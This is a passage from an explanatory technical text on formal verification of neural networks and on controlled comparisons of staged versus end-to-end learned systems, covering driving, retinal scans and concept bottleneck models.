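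ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks. The 2026 competition used the ten original properties and allowed 116 seconds per query. Checking the first four properties on all 45 networks brings the total to 186 queries. Three tools settled every query, including those on which Reluplex timed out, and found that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. With that time limit, the full set takes at most six hours on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

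Image classifiers remain much harder to verify, even when the images are tiny. One benchmark uses six networks for images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, trained with a method intended to make proof easier. The property to prove is that the label stays correct when every colour value in a given image changes by up to a small amount, such as 2 levels out of 255. The leading tool timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. In the competition, the best tool settled 63% of 60 queries, which were deliberately chosen to include many hard ones.

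The networks for which proofs succeed are often only modestly accurate. One of the six networks, trained to resist changes of 2 levels, labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that the label stays correct for 66.0%. For a network trained to resist changes of 8 levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Other benchmarks use smaller versions of practical models. One object detector, for example, has a much smaller network than the original and receives images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

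Dividing a task can also make verification harder. Some databases find records with a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determines which network runs next. Verifiers did not handle this switch well, so the benchmark based on this application uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because ordinary code chooses the network from two known inputs, and each network can be verified separately.

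Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. An early-stage tool did so 955 times, the tool in fourth place 94 times and the winner once. Rounding is one source of error, because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for a computer's rounded arithmetic. The organisers include some queries whose answers they already know, such as queries about networks built from logic puzzles, and they hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Anyone who relies on a proof in a safety case therefore also needs a reason to trust the tool that produced it.

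### When nobody can write the property down

The ACAS Xu properties describe situations a pilot would recognise, such as every encounter with an intruder directly ahead, whereas each image property covers only images whose pixel values are close to those of one picture. An engineer would much rather prove that a network detects the pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can define that set of images in terms of pixel values.

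Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, argue that this is a serious limitation because robustness around individual inputs is not evidence that an autonomous system is robust. They also suggest that some vision algorithms may be inherently impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, but that engineers could in principle specify useful properties for other learned components, such as planners. A planner's inputs are positions and speeds, so a person can state what it should do.

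In the gauge alarm, likewise, the stage that converts an angle to a pressure has a complete specification, but the specification of the angle stage depends on the phrase "a photograph of the dial, straightened with marks within three pixels", which nobody can translate into conditions on 4,096 brightness values.

One solution is to generate the images with a second network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on 2021 work by Sydney Katz and colleagues, in which a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator network produces the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller makes one network with four inputs, so the verifier can check the steering over a range of positions and headings. The proof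 covers every image that the generator can produce. Whether the real camera will produce images outside that set, for example when the taxiway is wet, remains an empirical question.

### An argument with two contracts

A perception stage can also have a specification that doesn't mention pixels, such as a limit on how far its output may be from the truth. Engineers can then prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the limit holds, and separately show that the perception stage stays within it. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes for such systems. The main difficulty is finding an assumption strong enough to make the rest of the system safe but weak enough for the perception stage to meet.

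As an invented example, suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let y be its true distance from the centre and z the perception stage's estimate. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimate, and wind moves it by some amount w of up to 0.3 metres in either direction:

y_next = y − z/2 + w

The two contracts are:

- Perception: whenever |y| ≤ 1, the error |z − y| is at most e.
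- Control: whenever |y| ≤ 1 and |z − y| ≤ e, the next position satisfies |y_next| ≤ 1.

Replacing z with y plus the error gives a next position of y/2 − error/2 + w, whose size is at most 0.5 + e/2 + 0.3. This is no more than 1 as long as e is at most 0.4 metres, so the control contract holds for e = 0.4. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, the perception contract limits the first error to 0.4 metres, and the control contract then keeps the car within 1 metre after the first step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the car never leaves the permitted zone.

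The control contract took a few lines of arithmetic and involved no images. The perception contract is the difficult one because it has to hold at every step, in every kind of light and on every road where the car will drive.

Both halves must also use exactly the same specification. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the network's specification once. Software then translates it into queries for a network verifier and code for a theorem prover, which checks proofs about the rest of the system. This removes one source of mismatch, but the approach still requires a specification that the network verifier can handle, which a camera-based stage usually lacks.

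### Proving everything except the camera

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of argument to a simulated car that keeps to its lane. A network called LaneNet detects the lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels. Further processing turns the detected markings into two numbers, the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and conventional code calculates the steering angle from them.

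For the proof, the team replaced the camera and the network with an abstraction, a simple function that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true position. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose a requirement that a car with perfect perception could be expected to meet. A combined measure of its distance and angle errors must not increase from one step to the next.
2. They divided the car's possible positions and angles, up to 1.2 metres and 15 degrees either way, into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
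3. In each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values. This accounts for any systematic bias, such as placing the car slightly too far left.
4. Around the typical estimate, they calculated the largest circle within which any estimate, from any position in the cell, would still meet the requirement.
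5. They wrote the result as a contract in the C programming language, and used a program checker called CBMC to verify it together with the code for the controller and a model of the car's motion.
6. They ran the real network on test images from the simulator and counted how often its estimates fell inside the circle.

Steps 4 and 5 provide the proof, while steps 3 and 6 are statistical. The size of the circle depends on how much error the controller can tolerate, not on the network's actual errors. The abstraction is also a global explanation of the perception system, since a person can read one linear formula and one radius per cell. Only step 6 provides evidence that the abstraction is faithful to that system.

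With the finest division, over 90% of estimates fell inside the circle in several cells, but in others very few did. The poor cells included those where the car was centred and pointing straight ahead. When the error is close to zero, almost any wrong estimate increases it, so the circle shrinks to nearly nothing. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem because the car is well placed there. The scores improved when they tested only on two-lane roads. A second study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, showed much the same pattern.

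The team proved that the car meets the requirement if every estimate falls inside its circle. Many of the real network's estimates fell outside, so the proof gives no guarantee about a car that uses that network. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as the probability that the system is safe, because the mix of test images may not match the conditions in which a car would drive. The percentages are more useful for identifying the positions and surroundings in which the perception system needs work.

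### When the error limit comes from test data

Suppose the team in the invented example has a much better network. They test it on 3,000 random images, and every error is below 0.4 metres. These tests don't prove that the error would be below 0.4 metres on every image, so they don't justify writing e = 0.4 into the perception contract and declaring the car safe.

By the calculation used earlier for stage tests, 3,000 passes give 95% confidence that the error exceeds 0.4 metres on fewer than 0.1% of images. If the camera takes ten images a second, the system makes 36,000 estimates an hour, so a rate of 0.1% would produce 36 violations, and the contract allows none. To claim that an hour's driving has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of any violation, the team would need to show a violation rate below about 1 in 36 million images, which takes about 108 million test images without a failure.

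The car can stay inside its zone despite a violation. In this example, a car at the exact centre of the lane can tolerate an error of 1.4 metres. But the proof no longer applies, and the team needs a different argument, perhaps about how many bad estimates in a row the car can tolerate. That argument depends on whether errors occur together. Glare that causes a bad estimate in one image is likely to cause bad estimates in the next ten, and a test on separate random images wouldn't show this.

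The 95% confidence also applies only to images drawn in the same way as the test set. A large error moves the car to a position it rarely occupies, where the camera's view may be unlike nearly all the test images, so one error can make the next more likely. A proved limit would cover those positions too, but an estimated limit covers them only to the extent that somebody tested them.

The control proof is still useful because it reduces a question about the whole car's behaviour to a question about one measurable error, and the team knows how large that error can be for the proof to hold. But the conclusion about the car is only as certain as the statistical evidence for the perception contract.

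### Whether a guarantee needs separate modules

In most of these cases, researchers obtained a guarantee by separating a part they could specify from a part they couldn't. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes modularity as an engineering aid rather than a prerequisite for guaranteeing a system's behaviour. It surveys algorithms that use predictions which may be wrong but still have provable limits on how badly they perform.

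A standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs £1 a day and buying them costs £100. Suppose she follows a forecast cautiously. If it predicts a season of at least 100 days, she rents for 49 days and buys on day 50. If it predicts a shorter season, she rents for 199 days and buys on day 200. The first rule does worst when the season ends on day 50, because she has spent £149 instead of £50. The second does worst when the season lasts at least 200 days, because she spends £299 instead of £100. She therefore never pays more than three times the minimum, however bad the forecast.

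This guarantee comes from limiting how far the decision depends on the prediction, so it needs no contract for the forecaster, which could be one large model or a chain of ten. For vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend safety monitors that reduce the trust needed in learned components. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that a safety mechanism can act only while the signal it needs is available and the action is still reversible. A skier can change her mind the next morning, but a car that is already too close to the vehicle in front may not be able to stop in time.

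A verifier can sometimes also handle an undivided system. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues combines a learned safety test, the control policy and the dynamics of the controlled system into a single network, and requires a proof over all possible states. Three tools settled all 12 queries. These systems have between two and six inputs, each with a physical meaning. Having few, meaningful inputs seems to matter more for proof than the number of stages. Task decomposition is one way to get such inputs, and it worked for ACAS Xu partly because earlier processing had already reduced the surroundings to seven numbers.

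Zhao and colleagues show that guarantees for each stage give a guarantee for the whole only under extra conditions on the interfaces. A chain of numerical stages needs a bound on how much each stage amplifies the errors it receives. In the gauge alarm, suppose that each pixel of error in the marks changes the angle reading by at most 0.5 degrees, and that the angle stage adds at most 1 degree of error. If the marks are within three pixels, the total error is at most 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5 degrees, within the alarm's limit of 2.7 degrees. Without the 0.5-degree bound, the limits on the two stages could not be combined into a guarantee for the alarm. Proving that bound for every possible photograph is itself a hard verification problem.

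## Controlled comparisons of staged systems and end-to-end models

A team cannot use learning theory or formal proof to determine how much accuracy it would gain or lose by dividing a particular task. The most direct way to find out is to build both a staged system and an end-to-end model and run them on the same test, which means doing the job twice. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a narrative review of driving systems, Kapse (2026) finds a shortage of both direct comparisons and shared benchmarks. Existing experiments rarely change only how the task is divided, so it takes some work to identify what caused the result.

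### Reading retinal scans with two networks or one

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) compared the two designs on a task from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The input is an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina built from reflected near-infrared light. The output is one of four recommendations: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral, or observation only.

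The team, which came mainly from DeepMind and Moorfields, wanted to separate two sources of variation. Scanners differ in contrast and noise, and patients differ in how a disease appears. An end-to-end model has to learn to cope with every combination, whereas a staged system can deal with the scanner in one stage and the disease in the next. Their staged system works as follows:

1. A segmentation network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover normal tissue, signs of disease and image faults. The result is a tissue map. The network learned from 877 scans. Ophthalmologists marked only about three of the 128 slices in each scan by hand, which took about as much work as marking 21 scans completely.
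2. A classifier takes the tissue map and recommends a referral. It learned from 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. The team ran the segmentation network on these scans and trained the classifier on the resulting maps, so the classifier learned from the kind of input it would receive in use.

The team tested the staged system on 997 other patients and worked out the right referral for each from later medical records, which included information unavailable at the time of the scan. The system was wrong for 55 patients, or 5.5%, and never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral. Of the eight experts who judged the same scans, the best two were wrong on 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them performed about as well as the system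 did from the scan alone.

The team built an end-to-end model by adding a small layer to the classifier's architecture so that it could accept raw scans, then training it on the same 14,884 scans and referral decisions. The end-to-end model was also wrong on 5.5% of patients.

Dividing the task therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy. De Fauw and colleagues concluded that they could choose the staged design for its other advantages, such as a tissue map that a doctor can inspect. Testing whether the map explains the recommendation requires separate experiments. The map also seems to keep the information needed for these four recommendations, since a model with access to the full scan did no better. The team warns that this may not be true of other diseases, because the map records only one class per point and discards finer details.

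The test could not have detected a small difference. The team calculated that a rival system's error rate would have to be below 3.9% or above 7.3% of patients to differ significantly from the staged system's. One design could therefore be wrong on about 15 fewer patients per thousand without the difference being significant.

### Extra labels and extra predictions

The staged system had some advantages over the end-to-end model besides being divided into stages. The most obvious was the hand-marked slices, which gave it information about the retina that the end-to-end model never received.

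The staged system also averaged more predictions for each scan, 25 compared with the end-to-end model's five. De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of each network, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. In the staged system, each scan went through all five segmentation networks, and each of the five resulting maps went through all five classifiers. They found that averaging improved the staged system significantly, although going from four copies of each network to five made little difference. The result therefore doesn't show that one segmentation network and one classifier would match one end-to-end network.

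The end-to-end model also used the classifier's training settings, which the team had chosen because they worked well on tissue maps. A search for settings suited to raw scans might have found better ones.

All of this favoured the staged system, but the end-to-end model tied with it. On the original scanner, the staged system's extra labels and computation did not measurably improve accuracy. Both designs used methods from 2018, so the tie is a poor guide to how they would compare today, particularly if the end-to-end model were first trained on a large collection of unlabelled scans.

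### Replacing the scanner

The staged design was much more useful when the hospital's equipment changed. The team tested the system on 116 patients whose scans came from another manufacturer's device and had noticeably different contrast. The segmentation network marked layers of the retina that weren't there, and the system's recommendations were wrong for 46.6% of these patients.

The team then collected 152 scans from the new device, marked 527 slices by hand, and retrained the segmentation network on scans from both devices. They did not change the classifier. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. Five specialists who also had the patients' notes had error rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. With so few patients, the system's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. In a smaller trial with a third manufacturer's device, retraining on just six marked scans reduced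 the error rate on 61 scans from 16.4% to 9.8%.

What the classifier had learned about disease from nearly 15,000 scans therefore carried over to the new device without new referral decisions. The staged design probably saved effort, but the study doesn't measure how much, because the team did not retrain the end-to-end model for the new device. A few hundred new scans might have been enough to retrain it. Referral decisions were also fairly easy for this hospital to get, since many came from searching its existing records, whereas marking slices takes an ophthalmologist's time.

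Another reason retinal scan analysis is well suited to dividing the task into stages is that ophthalmologists already describe the retina in terms of layers, fluid and deposits, which gave the team a vocabulary for the interface between them. The task is also a single decision about a fixed image, and a wrong recommendation does not affect the next scan.

### Changing the input and the output of a driving model

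Driving is different because each action changes the next input, so one error can make the next more likely.

*Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving system with three stages. A perception network divides the camera image into "road" and "not road". A second network, the driving policy, uses this map to choose two points for the car to drive through, 5 and 20 metres ahead. Conventional code then calculates the steering and throttle. The policy learned by imitating 28 hours of automated driving in the CARLA simulator, on streets without other traffic.

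The team trained four versions of the policy, one for each combination of input and output. The input was either the camera image or the road map, and the output was either points to drive through or direct steering and throttle commands. The team trained all four in one simulated town in clear weather, then measured how many of 25 trips each version completed under the training conditions, in a new town, in new weather, and in a new town with new weather.

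With the camera image as input, the version that chose points and the version that set the steering and throttle did about equally well in the training conditions. In the new town, the version that chose points completed roughly twice as many trips as the other. Neither completed any trips in the new weather. The version that set the steering and throttle from the road map completed some trips in the new weather but was weak overall. The full staged system did best in both the training conditions and the new ones. Choosing points therefore helped with the change of town and using the road map helped with the change of weather, so the system needed both.

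The team also tested the policies on a one-fifth-scale truck without further training, giving each 11 short drives on real roads. The best version that used camera images completed 3. The staged system completed 9, and all 11 when the team had artificially varied its training images. On three longer routes of about a kilometre each, the staged system missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt and once got stuck on a kerb.

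Much of this advantage came from better data. The team trained the perception network on Cityscapes, a public set of more than 20,000 labelled photographs of real streets, while the versions that used camera images were trained only on simulated ones. In a separate test, the team scored how well the predicted road region overlapped the true one, with 100 as a perfect match. A perception network trained on simulated images scored 97.5 in simulation but only 56.7 on real photographs. The network trained on Cityscapes scored 92.2 in simulation and 87.4 on real photographs. If the team had trained every stage in the simulator, the staged system would probably have done much worse on real roads.

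Dividing the task did, however, make it possible to use those photographs. Cityscapes labels show where the road is but not how to steer, so they can be used to train the perception stage but not to directly train a model that maps images to steering. Being able to use data that other people collected for other purposes is a benefit of dividing a task, even if no stage becomes easier to learn.

The drawback was a very narrow interface. A map of road and not-road omits lane markings, signs and traffic lights, and shows other vehicles only as gaps in the road. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would need all of this information. Their result covers following roads and making turns on empty streets.

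### Separating labels from structure

A staged system usually differs from an end-to-end model in its structure and in the labels it learns from. *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) includes a control that separates the effects of these two differences.

The experiments used video games as simulators. In two tasks, a network had to steer a car through a city or a dirt bike along a trail while conventional code held the speed constant. The networks learned from about three and a half hours of driving by the game's autopilot, and the researchers tested them on 40 routes in parts of the game world the networks had never visited. Some networks received only the camera image. Others also received intermediate maps showing the distance to each point, the type of object there, its motion and its surface colour. With perfect maps taken directly from the game,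 networks completed about twice as many routes as those given only the image. In a third task, a battle in a maze, networks given the maps defeated over 20% more enemies.

Perfect maps are not available on a real road, so the team also trained a network to predict them from the camera image. The predicted maps still improved performance significantly in all three tasks.

The control network had exactly the same structure as the one that predicted maps, but it was trained only on the autopilot's steering, with no labels for what its layers should produce. On routes used in training, it did about as well as the network with labels, completing 97% of the city routes compared with 100%, and 100% of the trail routes compared with 94%. On new routes, it needed about ten times as much training data to match the network with labels.

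The structure alone therefore gave little benefit, and most of the improvement came from the intermediate labels. Both networks had learned the training routes almost perfectly, so the labels helped by improving performance in new places. This fits the theoretical argument that intermediate labels rule out models that fit the training data by luck.

Maps of distance and object type helped most, while maps of motion and surface colour helped less. A team that divides a task at a badly chosen point could therefore pay for labels and gain very little.

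Zhou and colleagues, however, gave their steering network the original camera image along with the maps, so they did not test a strict interface. An error or omission in a map did not have to affect the steering. This protects accuracy but removes most of the benefit for assurance, because a contract on the maps would not limit what the network does in response to the image. As in Gülçehre and Bengio's puzzle, a program produced the labels, so nobody had to label the data by hand.

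### Joint training as a middle design

A team can also keep separate modules with labelled outputs but train them together on the final result. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD, a driving model published in 2023, as the turning point towards this approach. UniAD has modules that detect and track other road users, map the road, forecast how everything will move, and predict which areas will be occupied. A learned planner then chooses the car's path, and a final step moves it away from areas likely to be occupied.

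*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that the modules exchange learned vectors called queries. Engineers can decode these vectors into object lists and maps that a person can read. But the planner uses the vectors themselves, so it may respond to information that the decoded version doesn't show.

One reason to train modules jointly is that they can learn to supply what the planner needs. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that UniAD's motion and occupancy predictions made its planning safer. But training those modules also required extra labels. *GenAD* (2024) describes a competing model that collided more often than UniAD, and points out that UniAD was trained on tracking and occupancy labels that the other model did not use.

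Results from another rival suggest that a model can do well without these modules. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, which drops the separate modules and the hand-made three-dimensional labels they need. Its plans for three seconds ahead led to collisions in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.71% for UniAD.

These collision figures come from open-loop tests, in which the model proposes a path for a recorded drive and the recording plays on unchanged. Such a test can't show whether the model would recover from its own errors. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the model's plan and generates the next camera image from the new position. UAD also did well in this kind of test, beating VAD, a successor of UniAD, by 41 points on the driving score. The two systems differ in many ways, so this result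 can't isolate the effect of the modules.

*HiP-AD* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of one design feature, the one-way flow of information from perception to planning. It compares two versions of the same driving model on a small closed-loop test. One version finishes its perception steps before it begins to plan. The other alternates between perception and planning, so that each can influence the other, and it performed significantly better. One-way flow therefore reduced accuracy, at least in that model.

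Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that allowing information to flow both ways between modules makes assurance harder. With fixed interfaces, a team can assure each module separately and later replace one without repeating the work for the whole car. Once modules depend on each other in both directions, every value they exchange may be within its permitted range while the reasoning is still circular. Suppose a car plans to merge into a gap. The prediction module takes the plan into account and forecasts that the driver behind will slow down. The planner then uses this forecast to conclude that merging is safe. Both modules have met their specifications, but neither has checked the assumption that the driver will slow down.

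Joint training also doesn't guarantee that every part uses the others' outputs. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of how driving models handle turns, found that UniAD's final collision-avoidance step doesn't use the map of drivable areas that UniAD produces. When this step moved a point on the path by more than a metre, it moved the path off the drivable area in 4.6% of cases and back onto it in 0.6%.

### Replacing the planner and keeping the perception

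Because UniAD's modules have readable outputs, an experimenter can replace one and leave the rest unchanged. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaced the planner, connecting UniAD's frozen perception modules to 16 conventional planners, which follow written rules and equations and contain nothing learned. These planners received the car's own motion, a navigation command, and the objects, forecasts and road maps that UniAD decodes, but not its internal vectors.

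He tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that recreates real drives as realistic camera images and adds cars to them. Its 436 scenarios are scored from 0 to 100, based on how much of the route the car completes and how safely and smoothly it drives. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the conventional planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The best of these, which scored 41.8, first searches for a path around stationary obstacles that the car can physically follow. It then adjusts speed and steering over the next three seconds to avoid where other vehicles are expected to be at each moment.

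| Car added to the scenario | UniAD's planner | Best conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering towards the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

The conventional planner started more cautiously, but slower driving doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the planner gained most, 14.6 points, in the scenarios where both planners drove at nearly the same speed. It gained nothing against cars that steered towards it. UniAD's forecasts don't predict that behaviour, and errors in the forecasts affect any planner that relies on them.

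Swapping the planners also helped to locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the conventional planner completed the route using the same perception, so the fault was in the original planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not tell whether the perception or the planning had failed. Finding out would have required giving the planners the true positions of the other cars, which he leaves for future work.

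This experiment compares a learned stage with a conventional one within a staged system, so it doesn't show that staged systems beat undivided ones. One learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the conventional planners. Other recent models have scored as high as 54.7 on different versions of the simulator. Look treats those results as only indicative because UniAD's score varies between 25.7 and 34.5 across versions.

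UniAD's planner may also have been a weak baseline. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaced it with another learned planner, which raised the driving score on a closed-loop test called Dev10 from about 45 to 59.4. Further changes, such as looking further ahead for collisions, raised it to 75.2. The original planner compresses everything about the scene into a single vector before it chooses a path, while the replacement has a separate vector for each criterion it scores, such as collision risk. Training the original planner to score the same criteria lowered its driving score to 40.5. Part of the improvement therefore came from dividing the work within a learned planner.

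When planners receive the true positions of other road users, conventional and learned methods seem to work best together. On a difficult set of scenarios from nuPlan, another closed-loop test, Look's best conventional planner scored 79.3. A learned planner scored 69.2 alone and 82.0 when rules refined its output.

### Splitting a long task for a language model

With language models, a team can divide a task much more finely, into thousands of steps that the same model carries out one at a time. This can improve accuracy. Suppose a company wants to know the total number of crates recorded on 10,000 handwritten delivery notes, and a language model misreads the number on 0.1% of them.

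If the model reads each note once and ordinary code adds up the numbers, the chance that every reading is right is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead the model reads each note three times and the code keeps the number that appears at least twice. If the errors are independent, two or more readings of a note are wrong about 3 times in a million. The chance that the code keeps the right number for all 10,000 notes rises to 97%, with three times the computation.

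Dividing the task makes voting possible because the model usually gets each small step right. If the model read the whole stack at once and gave only a total, nearly every total would be wrong, usually by a different amount, so the correct total would not win a majority.

As with redundant sensors, the calculation holds only if the errors are independent, because repeating a step corrects random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose instead that the model misreads ten badly smudged notes every time and reads all the others perfectly. Its error rate is still 0.1%, but all the votes on each of those ten notes agree on a wrong reading.

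The task must also divide into largely independent steps. If one note reads "same again as last week", the model can't interpret it without the earlier note. The designer then has to decide what each step should pass to the next, and an error in that information can spread to later steps. Fine division therefore suits long, repetitive tasks in which each step needs only a little information from the others. It suits a task like planning a research project less well, because a sensible first step depends on what the later steps will need.

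### What a comparison can hold constant

An ideal comparison would give both designs the same labels, the same computation and the same amount of tuning, but even one of these is hard to equalise in practice.

An experimenter could give the end-to-end model the intermediate labels as well, so that both systems train on the same labels. De Fauw and colleagues, for example, could have trained their end-to-end network to produce a tissue map as a side task, without making the referral depend on it. If that network had beaten the staged system, the interface would have been reducing accuracy. Alternatively, an experimenter could fix the budget and let each team spend it on whichever labels suit its design. This is closer to the choice a company faces, but the result would depend on what labels cost locally.

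Differences in computation can also matter after training. UAD processes 7.2 images a second, 3.4 times as many as UniAD. At 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), a car would travel 2.8 metres between plans with UAD and more than 9 metres with UniAD. An open-loop test that waits for each plan does not measure the effect of this delay.

Tuning is the hardest to measure, because researchers usually put more effort into the design they are proposing. Look guarded against this to some extent by tuning his planners on one dataset and using the same settings in HUGSIM. But he tried 16 planners, and his headline figure is the best one's score. The 16 averaged 33.5, only 1.5 points above UniAD's planner. The best one's lead of nearly ten points is about seven times its standard error, which is too large to be luck, but a team that picked a conventional planner at random should expect a much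 smaller gain.

The choice of test can reverse the result. In Look's open-loop tests, one conventional planner collided less often than UniAD's planner by a strict measure (0.14% against 0.53%) but more often by a coarser one (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarser measure misplaced it. *LaWanle* found that UniAD handled 57.1% of turns correctly on one benchmark, the best result of any model tested there, but only 9.2% and 4.3% on two others.

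Benchmark designers also decide which errors to penalise. The planner that did best in HUGSIM scored 81.6 on nuPlan's standard scenarios, while a simpler conventional planner that follows the mapped route scored 90.0. Planners that search for their own path tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises but HUGSIM does not.

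## Experiments on whether intermediate outputs explain the result

Comparing accuracy can show how much dividing a task reduces it, but not whether the values passed between the stages explain the answer. In the retinal system, a doctor can see fluid in the retina on the tissue map. The map explains an urgent referral only if the classifier responded to the fluid. If the classifier responded to some other pattern in the map that tends to accompany fluid, the explanation is convincing but wrong.

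Most experiments on this question use a simple kind of two-stage system, whose intermediate output is a short list of named features.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied systems of the form

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is an input such as a knee X-ray. The first stage, g, turns the input into k numbers, one for each named concept, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The second stage, f, receives only those k numbers and predicts the answer ŷ, such as the severity of arthritis. The k numbers are the bottleneck, because everything f can use from the X-ray has to pass through them. Each training example needs an input, the true concepts and the true answer.

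The team compared three ways of training the two stages:

- Independent: g learns to predict the true concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In use, f receives g's predictions, which may differ from anything in its training data.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both stages learn together, by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. As it approaches zero, the system becomes an ordinary end-to-end model.

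The experiments used two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists already use. The other was to classify 11,788 photographs of birds into 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
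| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last row shows an end-to-end model that learned from the same intermediate labels, a control that the comparison on retinal scans lacked. The difference in error between this model and the staged systems is roughly the error that the interface adds. On the X-rays, the interface added no measurable error. On the birds, it added about 4 percentage points with joint training of the stages and about 8 with separate training.

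On the X-rays, the sequential system also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end model. Dividing the bird task did not similarly reduce the amount of data needed.

Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts could be read out of an end-to-end model after training, without a built-in interface. They fitted a simple formula to predict the concepts from the model's internal values. On the birds, it got 9.3% of concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the staged systems. Even a formula that recovers a concept accurately doesn't show that the model uses that concept, or how to change it alone and observe the effect.

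### Correcting a concept

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can overwrite a concept's value and run the second stage again. For example, a radiologist who knows that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can use this to correct the prediction. Overwriting a concept also tests the explanation. If the second stage uses the concept as its label suggests, replacing a wrong value with the right one should usually improve the prediction.

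On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent system was slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but it did best when the team corrected all ten concepts. This makes sense because its second stage had learned from true concepts, which the corrections supplied.

One jointly trained system failed the test. With λ set to 0.01, which gave concepts very little weight in training, replacing its predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. Its second stage had learned to use numbers that did not represent the concepts they were labeled as. Measuring only the accuracy of the final answer would not have revealed this.

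Accuracy on the concepts doesn't show whether they explain the answer either. When Koh and colleagues replaced f with a simpler, linear model, the system was about as accurate as before on both concepts and answers, but it improved less when concepts were corrected, and they could not explain why.

The interface in the sequential and joint bird systems was not fully specified, because g passed on raw scores with no fixed value for "yes" or "no". To correct a concept to "yes", the team had to choose a number and used the 95th percentile of that concept's scores on the training photographs. Passing on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead made corrections simpler and more effective, but raised the joint system's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

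All these corrections came from the datasets' own labels, not from people using the system, so the experiments measured only how the model responds to correct information. Later experiments tested whether people supply correct information, and the results were less encouraging.

### How a score can carry the answer

Suppose a bird model has one concept, "striped chest", and must distinguish two invented species, A and B, which both have striped chests. The true concept is no help at all in telling them apart. Joint training can nevertheless produce a system that always gets the species right:

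1. The first stage outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a person reads anything above 0.5 as "yes".
2. The training procedure rewards any change that improves the final answer, so the first stage comes to give species A a score of about 0.92 and species B about 0.98.
3. The second stage learns to answer "A" when the score is below 0.95 and "B" when it is above.

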